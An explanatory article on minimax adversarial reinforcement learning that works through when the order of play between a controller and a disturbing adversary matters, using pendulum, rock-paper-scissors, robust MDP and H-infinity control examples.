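# Simultaneous and sequential play in minimax adversarial reinforcement learning: when the adversary's reaction can be ignored

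## A controller, an adversary and the order in which they act

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Minimax adversarial reinforcement learning uses two learners, a controller that tries to raise the reward and an adversary that tries to lower it by disturbing the environment within a fixed limit. Engineers mostly use the method for machines trained in simulation. No simulator gets friction, masses and motors exactly right, so a controller that has adapted too closely to the simulator can fail on the real machine. A controller that withstands the worst disturbance within the limit should also withstand simulator errors that are no worse than the limit allows.

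The usual model is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) and Lee and Lee's *Taming the Adversary* (2026) both still start from this model. In *Taming the Adversary*, the controller and adversary choose simultaneously at each step. Assuming simultaneous choice is convenient because the controller doesn't have to work out how the adversary would react to every action it might take. The assumption makes no difference in some games, but in others the side that moves second wins outright.

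### The pushed pendulum

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) trained controllers on several simulated machines, the simplest of which was a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The state x is four numbers, the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole. The controller pushes the cart sideways to keep the pole upright, and the adversary pushes on the middle of the pole to bring it down. A policy is a rule that turns the state into an action (or probabilities over actions). *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya) had earlier set up a similar contest for swinging a pendulum up from rest. The resulting controller coped with changes in weight and friction that a standard one could not handle.

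At every instant the controller receives a reward r, which is higher the closer the pole is to upright and lower the more effort the controller spends. What it wants is a large total over time. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, write the objective in continuous time as

V(x) = max over u, min over ξ in Ω, of ∫ e^(−ρt) r(x_t, u_t) dt

The controller's action is u, the disturbance is ξ, and Ω is the set of disturbances the adversary may use. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later reward. The value function V is the total discounted reward from state x onwards when both sides play as well as they can. Ω must be limited because an adversary with unlimited force could always knock the pole over, and the controller would learn nothing.

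An infinite stretch of time is awkward to reason about, but the problem shrinks to a single instant. Suppose the state moves at rate f(x, u, ξ), and let p be the gradient of V, which measures how much the value changes as each part of the state changes. Over a short interval Δt the controller collects r·Δt, the value of the state changes by about pᵀf·Δt, and discounting takes away ρV·Δt. V(x) already counts everything the controller can secure, so under best play these must balance:

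ρV(x) = max over u, min over ξ, of H(x, u, ξ), where H(x, u, ξ) = r(x, u) + pᵀf(x, u, ξ)

The function H, called the Hamiltonian, is the current reward plus the rate at which the state's value changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review that shares its title with Morimoto and Doya's paper, traces the idea to Pontryagin's work on optimal control and the game version to Isaacs. The equation for V is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

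Lutter and colleagues assume that the reward splits into a part for the state and a cost for the action, r = q(x) − g(u), and that the undisturbed motion is a(x) + B(x)u. The drift a(x) describes what the pendulum does if nobody pushes, and the matrix B(x) turns the controller's action into motion. With a push ξ added to the motion,

H(x, u, ξ) = q(x) − g(u) + pᵀ(a(x) + B(x)u + ξ)

No term in this formula contains both u and ξ. A disturbance that made the pole heavier would introduce such a term, because it would change B(x) and therefore the effect of every action the controller takes.

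### Three orders of play

Fix the state and write H(u, ξ) for short. Assume also that every maximum and minimum below exists.

Suppose the controller commits to u first. The adversary sees u and plays its best response, the disturbance ξ that minimizes H(u, ξ). A controller that foresees this picks the u that makes this minimum as large as possible, and obtains the max-min value, max_u min_ξ H(u, ξ). The leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) writes it in this form for zero-sum games.

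If the adversary moves first, the controller observes the push ξ before choosing its action u, and the payoff is the minimum over ξ of the maximum over u (min-max).

When both choose unseen, neither side has anything to respond to, and the natural solution is a pair (u*, ξ*) from which neither gains by changing alone:

H(u, ξ*) ≤ H(u*, ξ*) ≤ H(u*, ξ) for every u and every ξ

Such a pair is a saddle point, or in game theory a Nash equilibrium. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) distinguishes simultaneous games, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's action, from sequential games, in which the second player observes the first player's action and adjusts to it.

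Seeing the other side's choice can only help, so max-min never exceeds min-max. For any particular u′ and ξ′,

min over ξ of H(u′, ξ) ≤ H(u′, ξ′) ≤ max over u of H(u, ξ′)

The left end does not depend on ξ′ and the right end does not depend on u′, so the inequality still holds when we choose u′ to maximize the left end and ξ′ to minimize the right end, which proves the claim.

The proof requires that each side's limit not depend on what the other side does. An example in *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) does not meet this requirement. With the signs reversed and a constant dropped, the payoff is −u² − ξ, where u and ξ each lie between −1 and 1 and their sum may not exceed 1. If the controller leads, it picks u = ½, the adversary can then go no higher than ξ = ½, and the payoff is −0.75. If the adversary leads, it picks ξ = 1, and the controller can do no better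 than −1. Going first is an advantage here because the leader's choice restricts the follower's options. This cannot happen when the limits are fixed, as in the pendulum problem.

If a saddle point (u*, ξ*) exists, the two orders give the same payoff. The controller can guarantee at least H(u*, ξ*) by playing u*, and the adversary can hold it to at most H(u*, ξ*) by playing ξ*, so max-min is at least this value and min-max is at most this value. Since max-min never exceeds min-max, both equal H(u*, ξ*). Isaacs' condition requires max-min and min-max of the Hamiltonian to be equal at every state and every value gradient.

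Authors differ less than they seem to on how often the two orders agree in practice. Bertsekas and Li (2025), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, call equality unlikely in practical adversarial problems and name a couple of important exceptions. Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, state that the order in their objective can be switched without changing the optimal actions or disturbances. Their claim covers a much narrower class of problems, and for some disturbances it also relies on an approximation.

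### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the order of moves can matter. A win for the controller counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If the controller moves first, the adversary picks the move that beats it, so max-min is −1. If the adversary moves first, the controller wins, so min-max is +1. None of the nine pairs of moves is a saddle point, because in each pair at least one player would do better by switching.

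Each side can instead commit to probabilities over the three moves. A controller that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability ⅓ each earns (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 on average against any reply, so max-min is at least 0. The adversary can do the same, so min-max is at most 0. Since max-min cannot exceed min-max, both are 0.

| Order of play | Controller's payoff, fixed moves | Controller's payoff, randomised moves |
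|---|---|---|
| Controller commits first | −1 | 0 |
| Adversary commits first | +1 | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | no saddle point | 0 |

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomisation closes the gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches his theorem to the worst-case value in robust reinforcement learning. The result depends on the follower seeing the leader's probabilities but not the move drawn from them. An adversary that saw the drawn move would win every round, so randomising would not help the leader.

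In rock-paper-scissors, every reply does equally well against a controller that randomises evenly, so the even mixture together with "always rock" is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a saddle point, because the controller would do better by switching to paper. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* notes that the Stackelberg equilibrium coincides with the Nash equilibrium whenever the latter exists, which is true of the payoff and the leader's commitment but not necessarily of the follower's reply.

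The same holds when the players have more than a handful of moves to choose from. Jin and colleagues show that the payoff sin(u + ξ) is smooth but has no saddle point in fixed choices. Whoever moves second can set the sum to anything, so the payoff is −1 if the adversary moves second and +1 if the controller does. This matters in robotics, where policies are often deterministic. Lee and Lee, for example, have both sides choose simultaneously using deterministic policies, and whether an equilibrium exists then depends on the payoff. Garrido-Merchán warns that a learner confined to deterministic policies cannot represent the solution of a game like matching pennies, and will cycle for as long as training lasts.

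### What "simultaneous" can mean

The word covers several questions, and a method can be simultaneous in answer to one of them and sequential in answer to another.

One sense of order is whether either player sees the other's action within a time step. In the pendulum experiment of Pinto and colleagues, both players observe the state and then act, so neither sees the other's current force. Garrido-Merchán points out that in a learned system, the adversary can react to the controller's action only if the adversary's network receives that action as an input.

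Training also has an order, separate from the order in which the players act. Pinto and colleagues alternate, improving the controller for some iterations while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary while the controller stays fixed. Lee and Lee instead update both policies by gradient steps on one shared loss. Neither schedule changes what the players observe while the pole is swinging, but the schedule can change which solution the training approaches. Garrido-Merchán interprets training as a Stackelberg game with the controller as leader when the adversary trains to convergence between controller updates, and as the simultaneous game when both learn at the same rate.

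After training, the controller's policy is fixed, and an adversary may be able to study it and respond. Pinto and colleagues tested for this by freezing the controller and training a new adversary against it. In such a test, the controller is the leader because it commits to its policy first, regardless of the order in which the players acted or updated during training.

The payoff during joint training is a poor guide to the result of that test. Garrido-Merchán works through a game that alternates between two states. In one state the players play matching pennies, where the controller wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. In the other the controller's payoffs are:

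| | Adversary's first action | Adversary's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's first action | 0 | 3 |
| Controller's second action | 2 | −1 |

Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Starting from matching pennies, the value of the game to the controller is 4.74. A controller that plays its first action 80% of the time earns 6.71 against one particular adversary, which exceeds the game's value only because that adversary makes mistakes. A best-responding adversary would hold the same controller to −1.26.

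A controller that chooses at the same time as the adversary can't see the adversary's move, but it can still take the adversary into account. Suppose the table above is a game on its own. A controller that ignores the adversary's incentives and assumes both adversary actions are equally likely expects an average of 1.5 from its first action and 0.5 from its second, so it always plays the first. An adversary that expects this plays its own first action, and the controller gets 0. At the saddle point, the controller instead plays each action half the time and earns 1 on average whatever the adversary does.

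The learned adversary in the pendulum experiment behaved similarly. When the pole was vertical and the cart was moving fast, it pushed in the direction of the cart's motion. Pinto and colleagues explain that pushing the opposite way would have been less effective, because the controller could then have steadied the pole by slowing the cart. The adversary could not see the controller's current action, yet its push suited what the controller could do next.

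Lutter and colleagues run into this distinction when the disturbance alters the matrix B(x). To get a formula for the controller's action, they replace the disturbed matrix with the undisturbed one, and they write that this implies both sides "must choose simultaneously". But leaving out the adversary's change to the matrix is a further assumption, because a controller at a saddle point would still allow for the change it expects.

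## Conditions under which the order of moves does not matter

Whether the Hamiltonian has a saddle point depends on how u and ξ enter it and on which values each player may choose. The strictest condition on the payoff is also the easiest to check.

### Separable payoffs

A payoff is separable if it is the sum of a term in the controller's action u and a term in the disturbance ξ, so that H(u, ξ) = F(u) + D(ξ). The adversary's choice then shifts the payoff of every action by the same amount, so it cannot change which action is best. For the same reason, the controller's choice cannot change which disturbance is worst. Both orders of play give max F + min D, and neither player gains anything by seeing the other's choice first.

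The pushed pendulum has a separable payoff. Collecting terms gives

H = [q(x) + pᵀa(x)] + [pᵀB(x)u − g(u)] + pᵀξ

If the adversary can push in any direction with magnitude at most α, it pushes directly against the value gradient p, choosing ξ* = −αp/|p|, and lowers the payoff by α|p|. The controller maximises pᵀB(x)u − g(u), which does not contain ξ. For a quadratic penalty g(u) = ½uᵀRu, where the matrix R weights the control effort, the best action is u* = R⁻¹B(x)ᵀp.

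The order of moves also doesn't matter when the disturbance is added to the action, provided the reward penalizes the action the controller requests. If a motor delivers u + ξ when the controller requests u, the motion term is pᵀB(u + ξ) = pᵀBu + pᵀBξ, which again splits into a term in u and a term in ξ. The order does matter if the reward penalizes the delivered action instead. For a single motor with b = pᵀB, the relevant part of the payoff is then b(u + ξ) − ½c(u + ξ)². A controller that sees ξ can cancel it and get b²/2c. A controller that commits first does best with u = b/c, but the adversary then shifts the delivered action by α and reduces the payoff to b²/2c − ½cα², so moving second is worth ½cα² to the controller.

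Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Minimizing Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game via Path Integral Control*, study a separable game with noise. Each player's input enters the motion through its own matrix (G_u or G_ξ), and each player bears a quadratic cost for its own input (R_u or R_ξ). They prove that max-min equals min-max if the equation for V has a smooth enough solution. With the signs reversed so that the controller maximises, the optimal policies are u* = R_u⁻¹G_uᵀp and ξ* = −R_ξ⁻¹G_ξᵀp.

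Neither formula contains the other player's action, but both contain p, the gradient of a value function that accounts for the adversary. In the pendulum problem, the term −α|p| remains in the equation for V and lowers the value of states from which a push could bring the pole down, so the controller steers away from them. Because the problem is separable, the controller does not need to predict the current push, but it still has to plan for pushes in general.

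### Concave-convex payoffs

Many disturbances do interact with the action. An uncertain mass, for example, changes how far a given force moves the cart. The two orders of play can still give the same value. Sion's minimax theorem of 1958, which generalises von Neumann's, shows that max-min equals min-max for payoffs that are continuous, concave in u for every ξ and convex in ξ for every u. It also requires both sides to choose from convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their points, and at least one set to be compact (closed and bounded, when choices are lists of numbers).

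A short proof is available when both sets are compact and the adversary has exactly one best response to each action. Let W(u) be the worst-case payoff of action u, let u* be the action with the best worst case, and let ξ* be the best response to u*. Move a small fraction t of the way from u* towards any other action u, and let ξ_t be the best response to this new action. Because u* has the best worst case and H is concave in u,

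W(u*) ≥ W(u* + t(u − u*)) ≥ (1 − t)H(u*, ξ_t) + tH(u, ξ_t) ≥ (1 − t)W(u*) + tH(u, ξ_t)

Subtracting (1 − t)W(u*) from both ends and dividing by t gives H(u, ξ_t) ≤ W(u*). As t shrinks to zero, ξ_t approaches ξ*, so H(u, ξ*) ≤ H(u*, ξ*). No action does better than u* against ξ*, which makes (u*, ξ*) a saddle point.

The final step fails if the adversary's best response jumps. For example, an adversary might wire a motor forwards (b = 1) or backwards (b = −1), so that a controller choosing input u receives a payoff of bpu − ½cu². If the controller commits first, the adversary answers any nonzero u with the wiring that makes bpu negative, so the controller's best choice is u = 0, for a payoff of 0. A controller that sees the wiring first earns p²/(2c). The order matters because the set {−1, 1} is not convex, even though the payoff is concave in u and linear in b. If b can take any value between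 −1 and 1, the adversary chooses b = 0, which disconnects the motor, and both orders give 0.

Sion's theorem also holds under the weaker condition that the payoff is quasi-concave in u and quasi-convex in ξ. When ξ is a single number, quasi-convexity means that the payoff never rises and then falls as ξ increases, so any payoff that only rises or only falls is quasi-convex in ξ.

The uncertain mass needs this weaker version. Let a force u accelerate a cart of mass m at the rate u/m, and let the adversary choose m between m₁ and m₂, both positive. The relevant part of the payoff is

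H(u, m) = pu/m − ½cu²

For a fixed mass, the controller's payoff is concave in u. For a fixed force, it decreases with m if pu is positive and increases with m if pu is negative. In the negative case it is concave in m, so the convex version of the theorem does not apply, but the quasi-convex version does. If p is positive, the saddle point is the heaviest mass, m* = m₂, and the best force for that mass, u* = p/(cm₂). With p = c = 1 and a mass between ½ and 2, the controller applies a force of ½ and receives a payoff of ⅛ whichever side moves first.

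The game still has a saddle point because it can be rewritten in terms of w = 1/m. The payoff pwu − ½cu² is linear in w, and w ranges over an interval, so the ordinary convex version of the minimax theorem applies. Replacing m with w only relabels the adversary's options, so it does not change the game. But the game is not separable, because the best force against a known mass m is p/(cm), which depends on the mass the adversary chooses. The controller does not need to see the mass, but it must work out that the adversary will choose the heaviest one.

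### Randomised choices

Randomising turns a finite game into one that meets Sion's conditions. If the controller plays action i with probability μᵢ and the adversary plays disturbance j with probability νⱼ, the expected payoff is the sum of μᵢνⱼH(i, j) over all pairs. This is linear in each player's probabilities, and each player's set of possible probabilities is convex and compact. Sion's theorem therefore implies von Neumann's result for finite games, including rock-paper-scissors. In the wiring example, an adversary that picks forwards or backwards by a fair coin makes the motor's average effect zero, as if b were 0.

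However, the equality holds only on average. In *Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Plaksin and Kalev (2024) argue that an average guarantee is unsuitable for expensive or safety-critical machines, whose operators need every run to go well. They look instead for conditions under which deterministic policies are enough.

### Isaacs' condition in continuous time

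The order of moves does not matter under Isaacs' condition, which requires the max-min and min-max of the Hamiltonian to be equal at every state and for every value gradient p. The value function V is unknown until the game is solved, but checking every p allows the condition to be verified from the reward and the equations of motion alone. The pushed pendulum and the cart of uncertain mass satisfy the condition, while the motor with two possible wirings and payoffs such as cos(u + ξ) do not.

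In the differential games that Plaksin and Kalev consider, the controller looks at the state at a series of moments and holds the action its policy chooses until the next moment, while the adversary may do anything in between. The controller's guaranteed result is its worst payoff as the gaps between moments shrink to zero. Plaksin and Kalev cite a theorem from Subbotin's work on differential games, which states that under Isaacs' condition the best result the controller can guarantee equals the best result the adversary can hold it to. It follows that neither player could guarantee more by also knowing the history of the motion or the opponent's current action. With gaps of a fixed length, seeing the opponent's current action can still help.

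Plaksin and Kalev use Isaacs' condition to simplify learning. A Q-function gives the total payoff from taking a particular pair of actions now and playing well afterwards. In general, max-min play and min-max play need separate Q-functions. They prove that under Isaacs' condition, if the value function V is smooth and the time steps are short enough, one Q-function approximately satisfies the equations for both. Policies computed from it guarantee each side a result within any chosen tolerance of the game's value. If the reward and the motion are also separable, the Q-function splits into one part for the controller's action and another for the adversary's, and each side can optimise its own part.

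In experiments on eight games, the two algorithms built on a shared Q-function performed best throughout. An algorithm that let one player see the other's next action usually did worse than one that trained a separate Q-function for each player without this information. That result is weak evidence about the value of the information, because the algorithm had to train the players in turn, which gave each half as many learning steps.

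If Isaacs' condition fails, randomising can still make the order of moves irrelevant in continuous time, as it does in finite games. Li and Li (2015), in *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition*, divide time into short intervals and let each player make a fresh random draw in each one. Players react to their opponent's actions only after a delay. As the intervals shrink, the values for the two orders of play converge to the same limit. For example, if the adversary rewires the motor at random in each interval, the forward and backward pushes soon average out.

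### When nature chooses the transition probabilities

Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning concerns decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The adversary, often called nature, chooses the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, from a set that represents the designer's uncertainty. The goal is to find the controller policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

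An example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, has three states. In the starting state the controller picks one of two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state with probability θ and otherwise to a bad one, and action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Both states lead back to the start, and only the good state earns a reward, of 1. Suppose that nature may choose any θ between 0 and 1. The controller's chance of reaching the good state then depends on whether nature sees the action before choosing:

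| Controller's policy | Nature does not see the action | Nature sees the action |
|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy | 0 | 0 |
| Best randomised policy | ½ | 0 |

Seeing the action gives nature no advantage against a deterministic policy, because nature can already predict the action. If the controller instead picks between its two actions with a fair coin, and nature cannot see the result, nature's choice of θ makes no difference, since ½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½ for every θ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the controller's expected total reward is then about 2.37. If nature can see the action, it sets θ = 0 after action 1 and θ = 1 after action 2, and the controller gets nothing.

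In the literature, this difference appears in the shape of the uncertainty set. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature chooses the probabilities separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may constrain one another, as when a single θ governs both actions. The 2024 review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* describes the (s,a)-rectangular nature as reacting to the action and the s-rectangular one as committing before it sees the action. If nature can choose separately for every action, it gains nothing from seeing the action, because it can prepare a worst case for each one in advance. Grand-Clément accordingly pairs (s,a)-rectangular problems with games of perfect information and s-rectangular problems with simultaneous-move games.

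The shape of the set also decides whether randomising can help. Let Z(a, P) be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows under transition probabilities P, and let the controller play a with probability φ(a). Its worst case in a given state is

- (s,a)-rectangular: the sum over a of φ(a) · min over P of Z(a, P)
- s-rectangular: the min over P of the sum over a of φ(a) · Z(a, P)

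With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the worst case of a mixture is the average of its actions' worst cases, so the best single action does at least as well as any mixture. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary must choose one P for all the actions at once. A P that is bad for one action may be good for another, so a mixture can have a better worst case than any single action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) found that every optimal policy may have to randomise when the set is s-rectangular. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, add that for sets with no rectangular structure, every optimal policy may also have to depend on the history, and even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard.

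By Sion's theorem, if nature's set in each state is convex and compact, the best worst-case value the controller can achieve by randomising equals the min-max value. In min-max, the controller responds to a known P and has no reason to randomise. The controller therefore has to randomise exactly in those states where max-min over deterministic actions differs from min-max. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites a similar result by Li and Shapiro, who use saddle points to characterise when deterministic optimal policies exist.

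The order in which the players commit to their policies is separate from what nature sees when it acts. In the three-state example, a randomising controller gets a payoff of zero if nature sees its action and a positive payoff if nature does not. In both cases, the payoff is the same whichever player announces its policy first. A designer who has proved that max and min can be swapped therefore still has to decide whether nature sees the action in the real system.

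Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the choice between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular models with a shop that orders stock each day without knowing demand. An (s,a)-rectangular model would let demand fall whenever the shop orders a lot and rise whenever it orders little. Customers do not know what the shop ordered, so an s-rectangular model is more realistic and leads to less cautious policies. The researchers consider the (s,a)-rectangular model reasonable for a car at a junction, because turning left and turning right lead to different roads with unrelated uncertainties.

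A single step can also combine simultaneous and sequential play. In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026), the controller and a strategic opponent randomise their actions simultaneously, and nature then picks the transition probabilities that are worst for the controller given the actions chosen. For example, a defender might face both an attacker and unreliable equipment. The method works because the opponent and nature minimise the same payoff that the controller maximises. If each player instead prepared for the transitions that were worst for itself, the game would no longer be zero-sum and the saddle-point equations would not apply.

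### When one side remembers more than the other

So far, nature could choose new transition probabilities at every step. Designers often assume instead that these probabilities are unknown but fixed, while the controller can remember what has happened. Wang and colleagues study this asymmetry by letting each side base its choices on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. For each of the nine combinations, they ask whether the robust Bellman equation, which computes the worst case one step at a time, gives the correct value for the whole game.

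| Nature's set | Controller | Combinations in which the equation is always correct |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | randomised or deterministic | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, convex | randomised | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, not convex | randomised | 7 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | deterministic | 6 of 9 |

The order of moves does not matter if max and min can be swapped in the Bellman equation at every state. They can then be swapped in the whole game, and its value is the same regardless of how much of the history each side can use. Sion's theorem permits the swap when the adversary's uncertainty set is convex and the controller can randomise. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. Convexity is then unnecessary, because the adversary's worst choice for each action does not depend on how often the controller plays it.

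The failures all occur where the controller can act on more information than nature can, and Wang and colleagues attribute them to learning. One of their counterexamples is the three-state process with a penalty of 1 in the bad state, where nature must permanently choose either θ = 0 or θ = 1. The Bellman equation gives a value of 0 because it treats every visit to the starting state as a new game. A controller with a memory can try an action at random, then repeat it if it reached the good state and switch if it did not. The first attempt earns 0 on average and every later one succeeds, for an expected total of about 3.84 with the same discounting as before. If nature could choose any θ between 0 and 1, it would choose ½, and the controller would have nothing to learn.

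A deterministic controller can gain from an information advantage even when nature's set is convex. It cannot randomize, but it can alternate between two actions, which has a similar effect on an opponent that cannot change its choice over time.

In all of these problems, the controller knows which state it is in. A robot with imperfect sensors often does not, and rectangularity may then not be enough to make the order of moves irrelevant. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example with hidden states in which the optimal value depends on whether the controller or nature moves first, even though nature's choices for different actions do not constrain one another.

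## How the length of a time step changes the value of moving second

Isaacs' condition compares the two orders of play at a single instant, but a digital controller holds each action until it next measures the state. Because the state changes during that time step, two players' actions that have separate effects at every instant can still interact over the step. Seeing the opponent's action at the start of the step may therefore give a player an advantage, even in a problem that satisfies the condition.

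To estimate roughly what moving second is worth, suppose both players hold their actions for a time h. If V is smooth enough, the payoff from this step onward is V(x) + h(H(u, ξ) − ρV(x)), plus a remainder of order h². Under Isaacs' condition the max-min and min-max of H are equal, so the order of play can affect the payoff only through the remainder. A run of length T has T/h steps, so these differences add up to a total of order h, which vanishes as the steps get shorter. But if min-max exceeds max-min by some amount G, moving second is worth about hG per step, or about TG over the whole run, however short the steps are.

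### One step of a linear-quadratic game

H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance, offers a case simple enough to solve exactly. Its literature works in costs, so in this example the controller minimises and the adversary maximises. The adversary has no fixed limit, but it pays for the disturbance it uses. If the state is a single number x, a step of length h looks like this:

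x′ = x + h(ax + bu + dξ)

cost = h(ru² − γ²ξ²) + Px′²

Here r weights control effort, γ² weights the disturbance, and Px′² is the cost of continuing from the new state. If the controller can keep the total cost of a run from x = 0 at or below zero, its own costs never exceed γ² times the disturbance energy (the sum of hξ²), so a smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee.

In continuous time this game is separable, but over a step of finite length h, squaring x′ produces the extra term 2Pbdh²uξ. Each side's push moves the state, which changes how much the other side's push matters.

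Suppose first that the controller has to choose u without seeing ξ. The terms in ξ² add up to (Pd²h² − γ²h)ξ². If this coefficient is positive, the adversary can raise the cost without limit by pushing harder, so the worst case is finite only for

γ² > Pd²h

The coefficient does not contain u, so the threshold is the same whether the adversary sees the controller's action or not.

A controller that sees ξ first can partly cancel it. Its best reply is

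u = −Pb(x + hax + hdξ)/(r + Pb²h)

which reduces the cost of continuing from P to Pr/(r + Pb²h) per unit of squared state. The adversary now gains less from a large push, and the worst case is finite for

γ² > Pd²h · r/(r + Pb²h)

With all constants equal to 1, the thresholds at h = 1 are 1 for a controller that does not see the disturbance and 0.5 for one that does. At h = 0.01, they are 0.01 and about 0.0099. Seeing the disturbance makes less difference in the shorter step because the controller can do little in response. A controller that sees a disturbance of size 1 changes its action by h/(1 + h), which is 0.5 at h = 1 and about 0.01 at h = 0.01.

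Between the two thresholds, the order of moves decides whether the worst case is finite. Above both, the order makes no difference to the worst case, because the cost is convex in u and concave in ξ, so the game has a saddle point. Sion's theorem requires at least one player's choices to be bounded, and here neither player's are, but Başar and Bernhard (1991), in *The Discrete-Time Minimax Design Problem With Perfect State Measurements*, point out that with quadratic costs one can restrict both players to bounded sets without affecting the saddle point. Seeing the disturbance still helps the controller against an adversary that plays badly, because it can respond to the actual disturbance.

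Whether a step of length h counts as short depends on the machine. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1 + Pb²h/r, so the step is short if Pb²h/r is much less than 1. If Pb²/r is 100, the thresholds differ by a factor of two at a step of 0.01, the same factor as at a step of 1 when every constant is 1.

### Thresholds over a whole run

The one-step thresholds fall towards zero only because the example holds P fixed. Over a long run, P depends on γ as well, since a cheaper disturbance makes every future state more expensive for the controller. Take a = 0 and b = d = r = 1, and charge the controller hx² per step for being away from zero. Solving each step for its saddle point gives

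P = h + P/(1 + hP(1 − 1/γ²))

For γ above 1 this has one positive solution. A controller that does not see ξ also needs γ² > hP, which becomes γ² > 1 + h² once we substitute the solution for P. A controller that sees ξ needs only γ² > hP/(1 + hP), which always holds when γ is above 1. For γ below 1, neither controller can keep the cost of a long run finite.

| Step length h | One step with P = 1, ξ unseen | One step with P = 1, ξ seen | Long run, ξ unseen | Long run, ξ seen |
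|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.0001 | 1 |

*Smallest γ² for which the worst case is finite.*

The same pair of conditions appears in discrete-time H-infinity control with many state variables. Let the matrices B and D carry the action and the disturbance into the next state, and scale the actions so that the control cost is |u|². For a controller that reacts only to the state, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give the condition that γ²I − DᵀPD be positive definite. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Competitive Control*, give the condition for a controller that also sees the current disturbance, which replaces P by

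P − PB(I + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀP

The subtracted term is how much the controller reduces the cost by reacting. Both conditions use the same recursion for P, so the controller's information affects which values of γ are achievable, but it doesn't change the saddle-point cost when both conditions hold.

Stoorvogel (1989), in *The discrete time H∞ control problem*, concluded that in discrete time a controller that reacts only to the state is not enough in general, and that it must also react to the disturbance. In the example, the controller needs to see the disturbance when γ² is between 1 and 1 + h². Control theorists still work with both kinds of controller. *Beyond Quadratic Costs* (2025) extends the theory for controllers that see the current disturbance. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, have both sides choose simultaneously when they train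 a quadrotor to withstand outside forces, so their controller must act without seeing the disturbance.

### One Q-function for both orders of play

For nonlinear games, the corresponding result is Plaksin and Kalev's theorem that one Q-function can approximately serve both orders of play. They consider a run of fixed length T without discounting, so the value function V(t, x) also depends on time. In the notation where the controller maximises and r is the reward rate, their Theorem 4.1 assumes Isaacs' condition and a V with continuous derivatives everywhere. For every bounded, closed region of states and every ε > 0, there is then a step length δ with the following property. However one divides the run into steps no longer than δ, some continuous function Q satisfies

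|Q(t, x, u, ξ) − hr − max over u′, min over ξ′, of Q(t + h, x′, u′, ξ′)| ≤ εh

in that region, and it satisfies the same inequality with min over ξ′ and max over u′ in the opposite order. These are the Bellman equations for the two orders of play, each with an error of at most εh.

The proof constructs Q explicitly, as

Q(t, x, u, ξ) = V(t, x) + h(∂V/∂t + H(x, u, ξ))

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for this problem is ∂V/∂t + max min H = 0, and under Isaacs' condition max min H equals min max H. With best play in either order, Q at the next step therefore reduces to V(t + h, x′). The only remaining error comes from estimating V(t + h, x′) by linear extrapolation from (t, x). Because V is smooth, this error is below εh when h is small enough. The errors over the whole run add up to at most εT, and if either side computes its policy from Q, its guarantee falls short of the game's value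 by at most that amount.

The theorem gives no figure for how small δ has to be. Plaksin and Kalev's experiments used steps of 0.2 to 1 unit of time, in runs of 2 to 20 units. Smoothness is also a strong assumption. Several of their test games score the players by the final distance from a point, and distance has a kink at that point, so V is not smooth there. Their algorithms did well on these games anyway, which suggests the method can work outside the conditions of the proof.

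Even when every assumption holds, the game with steps may have no equilibrium in deterministic policies. In Plaksin and Kalev's example, the state x starts at 0 and moves at the rate u + ξ for one unit of time. Each player chooses −1 or 1, and the controller receives −x² at the end. The motion is separable, so Isaacs' condition holds, and the value function is V = −x².

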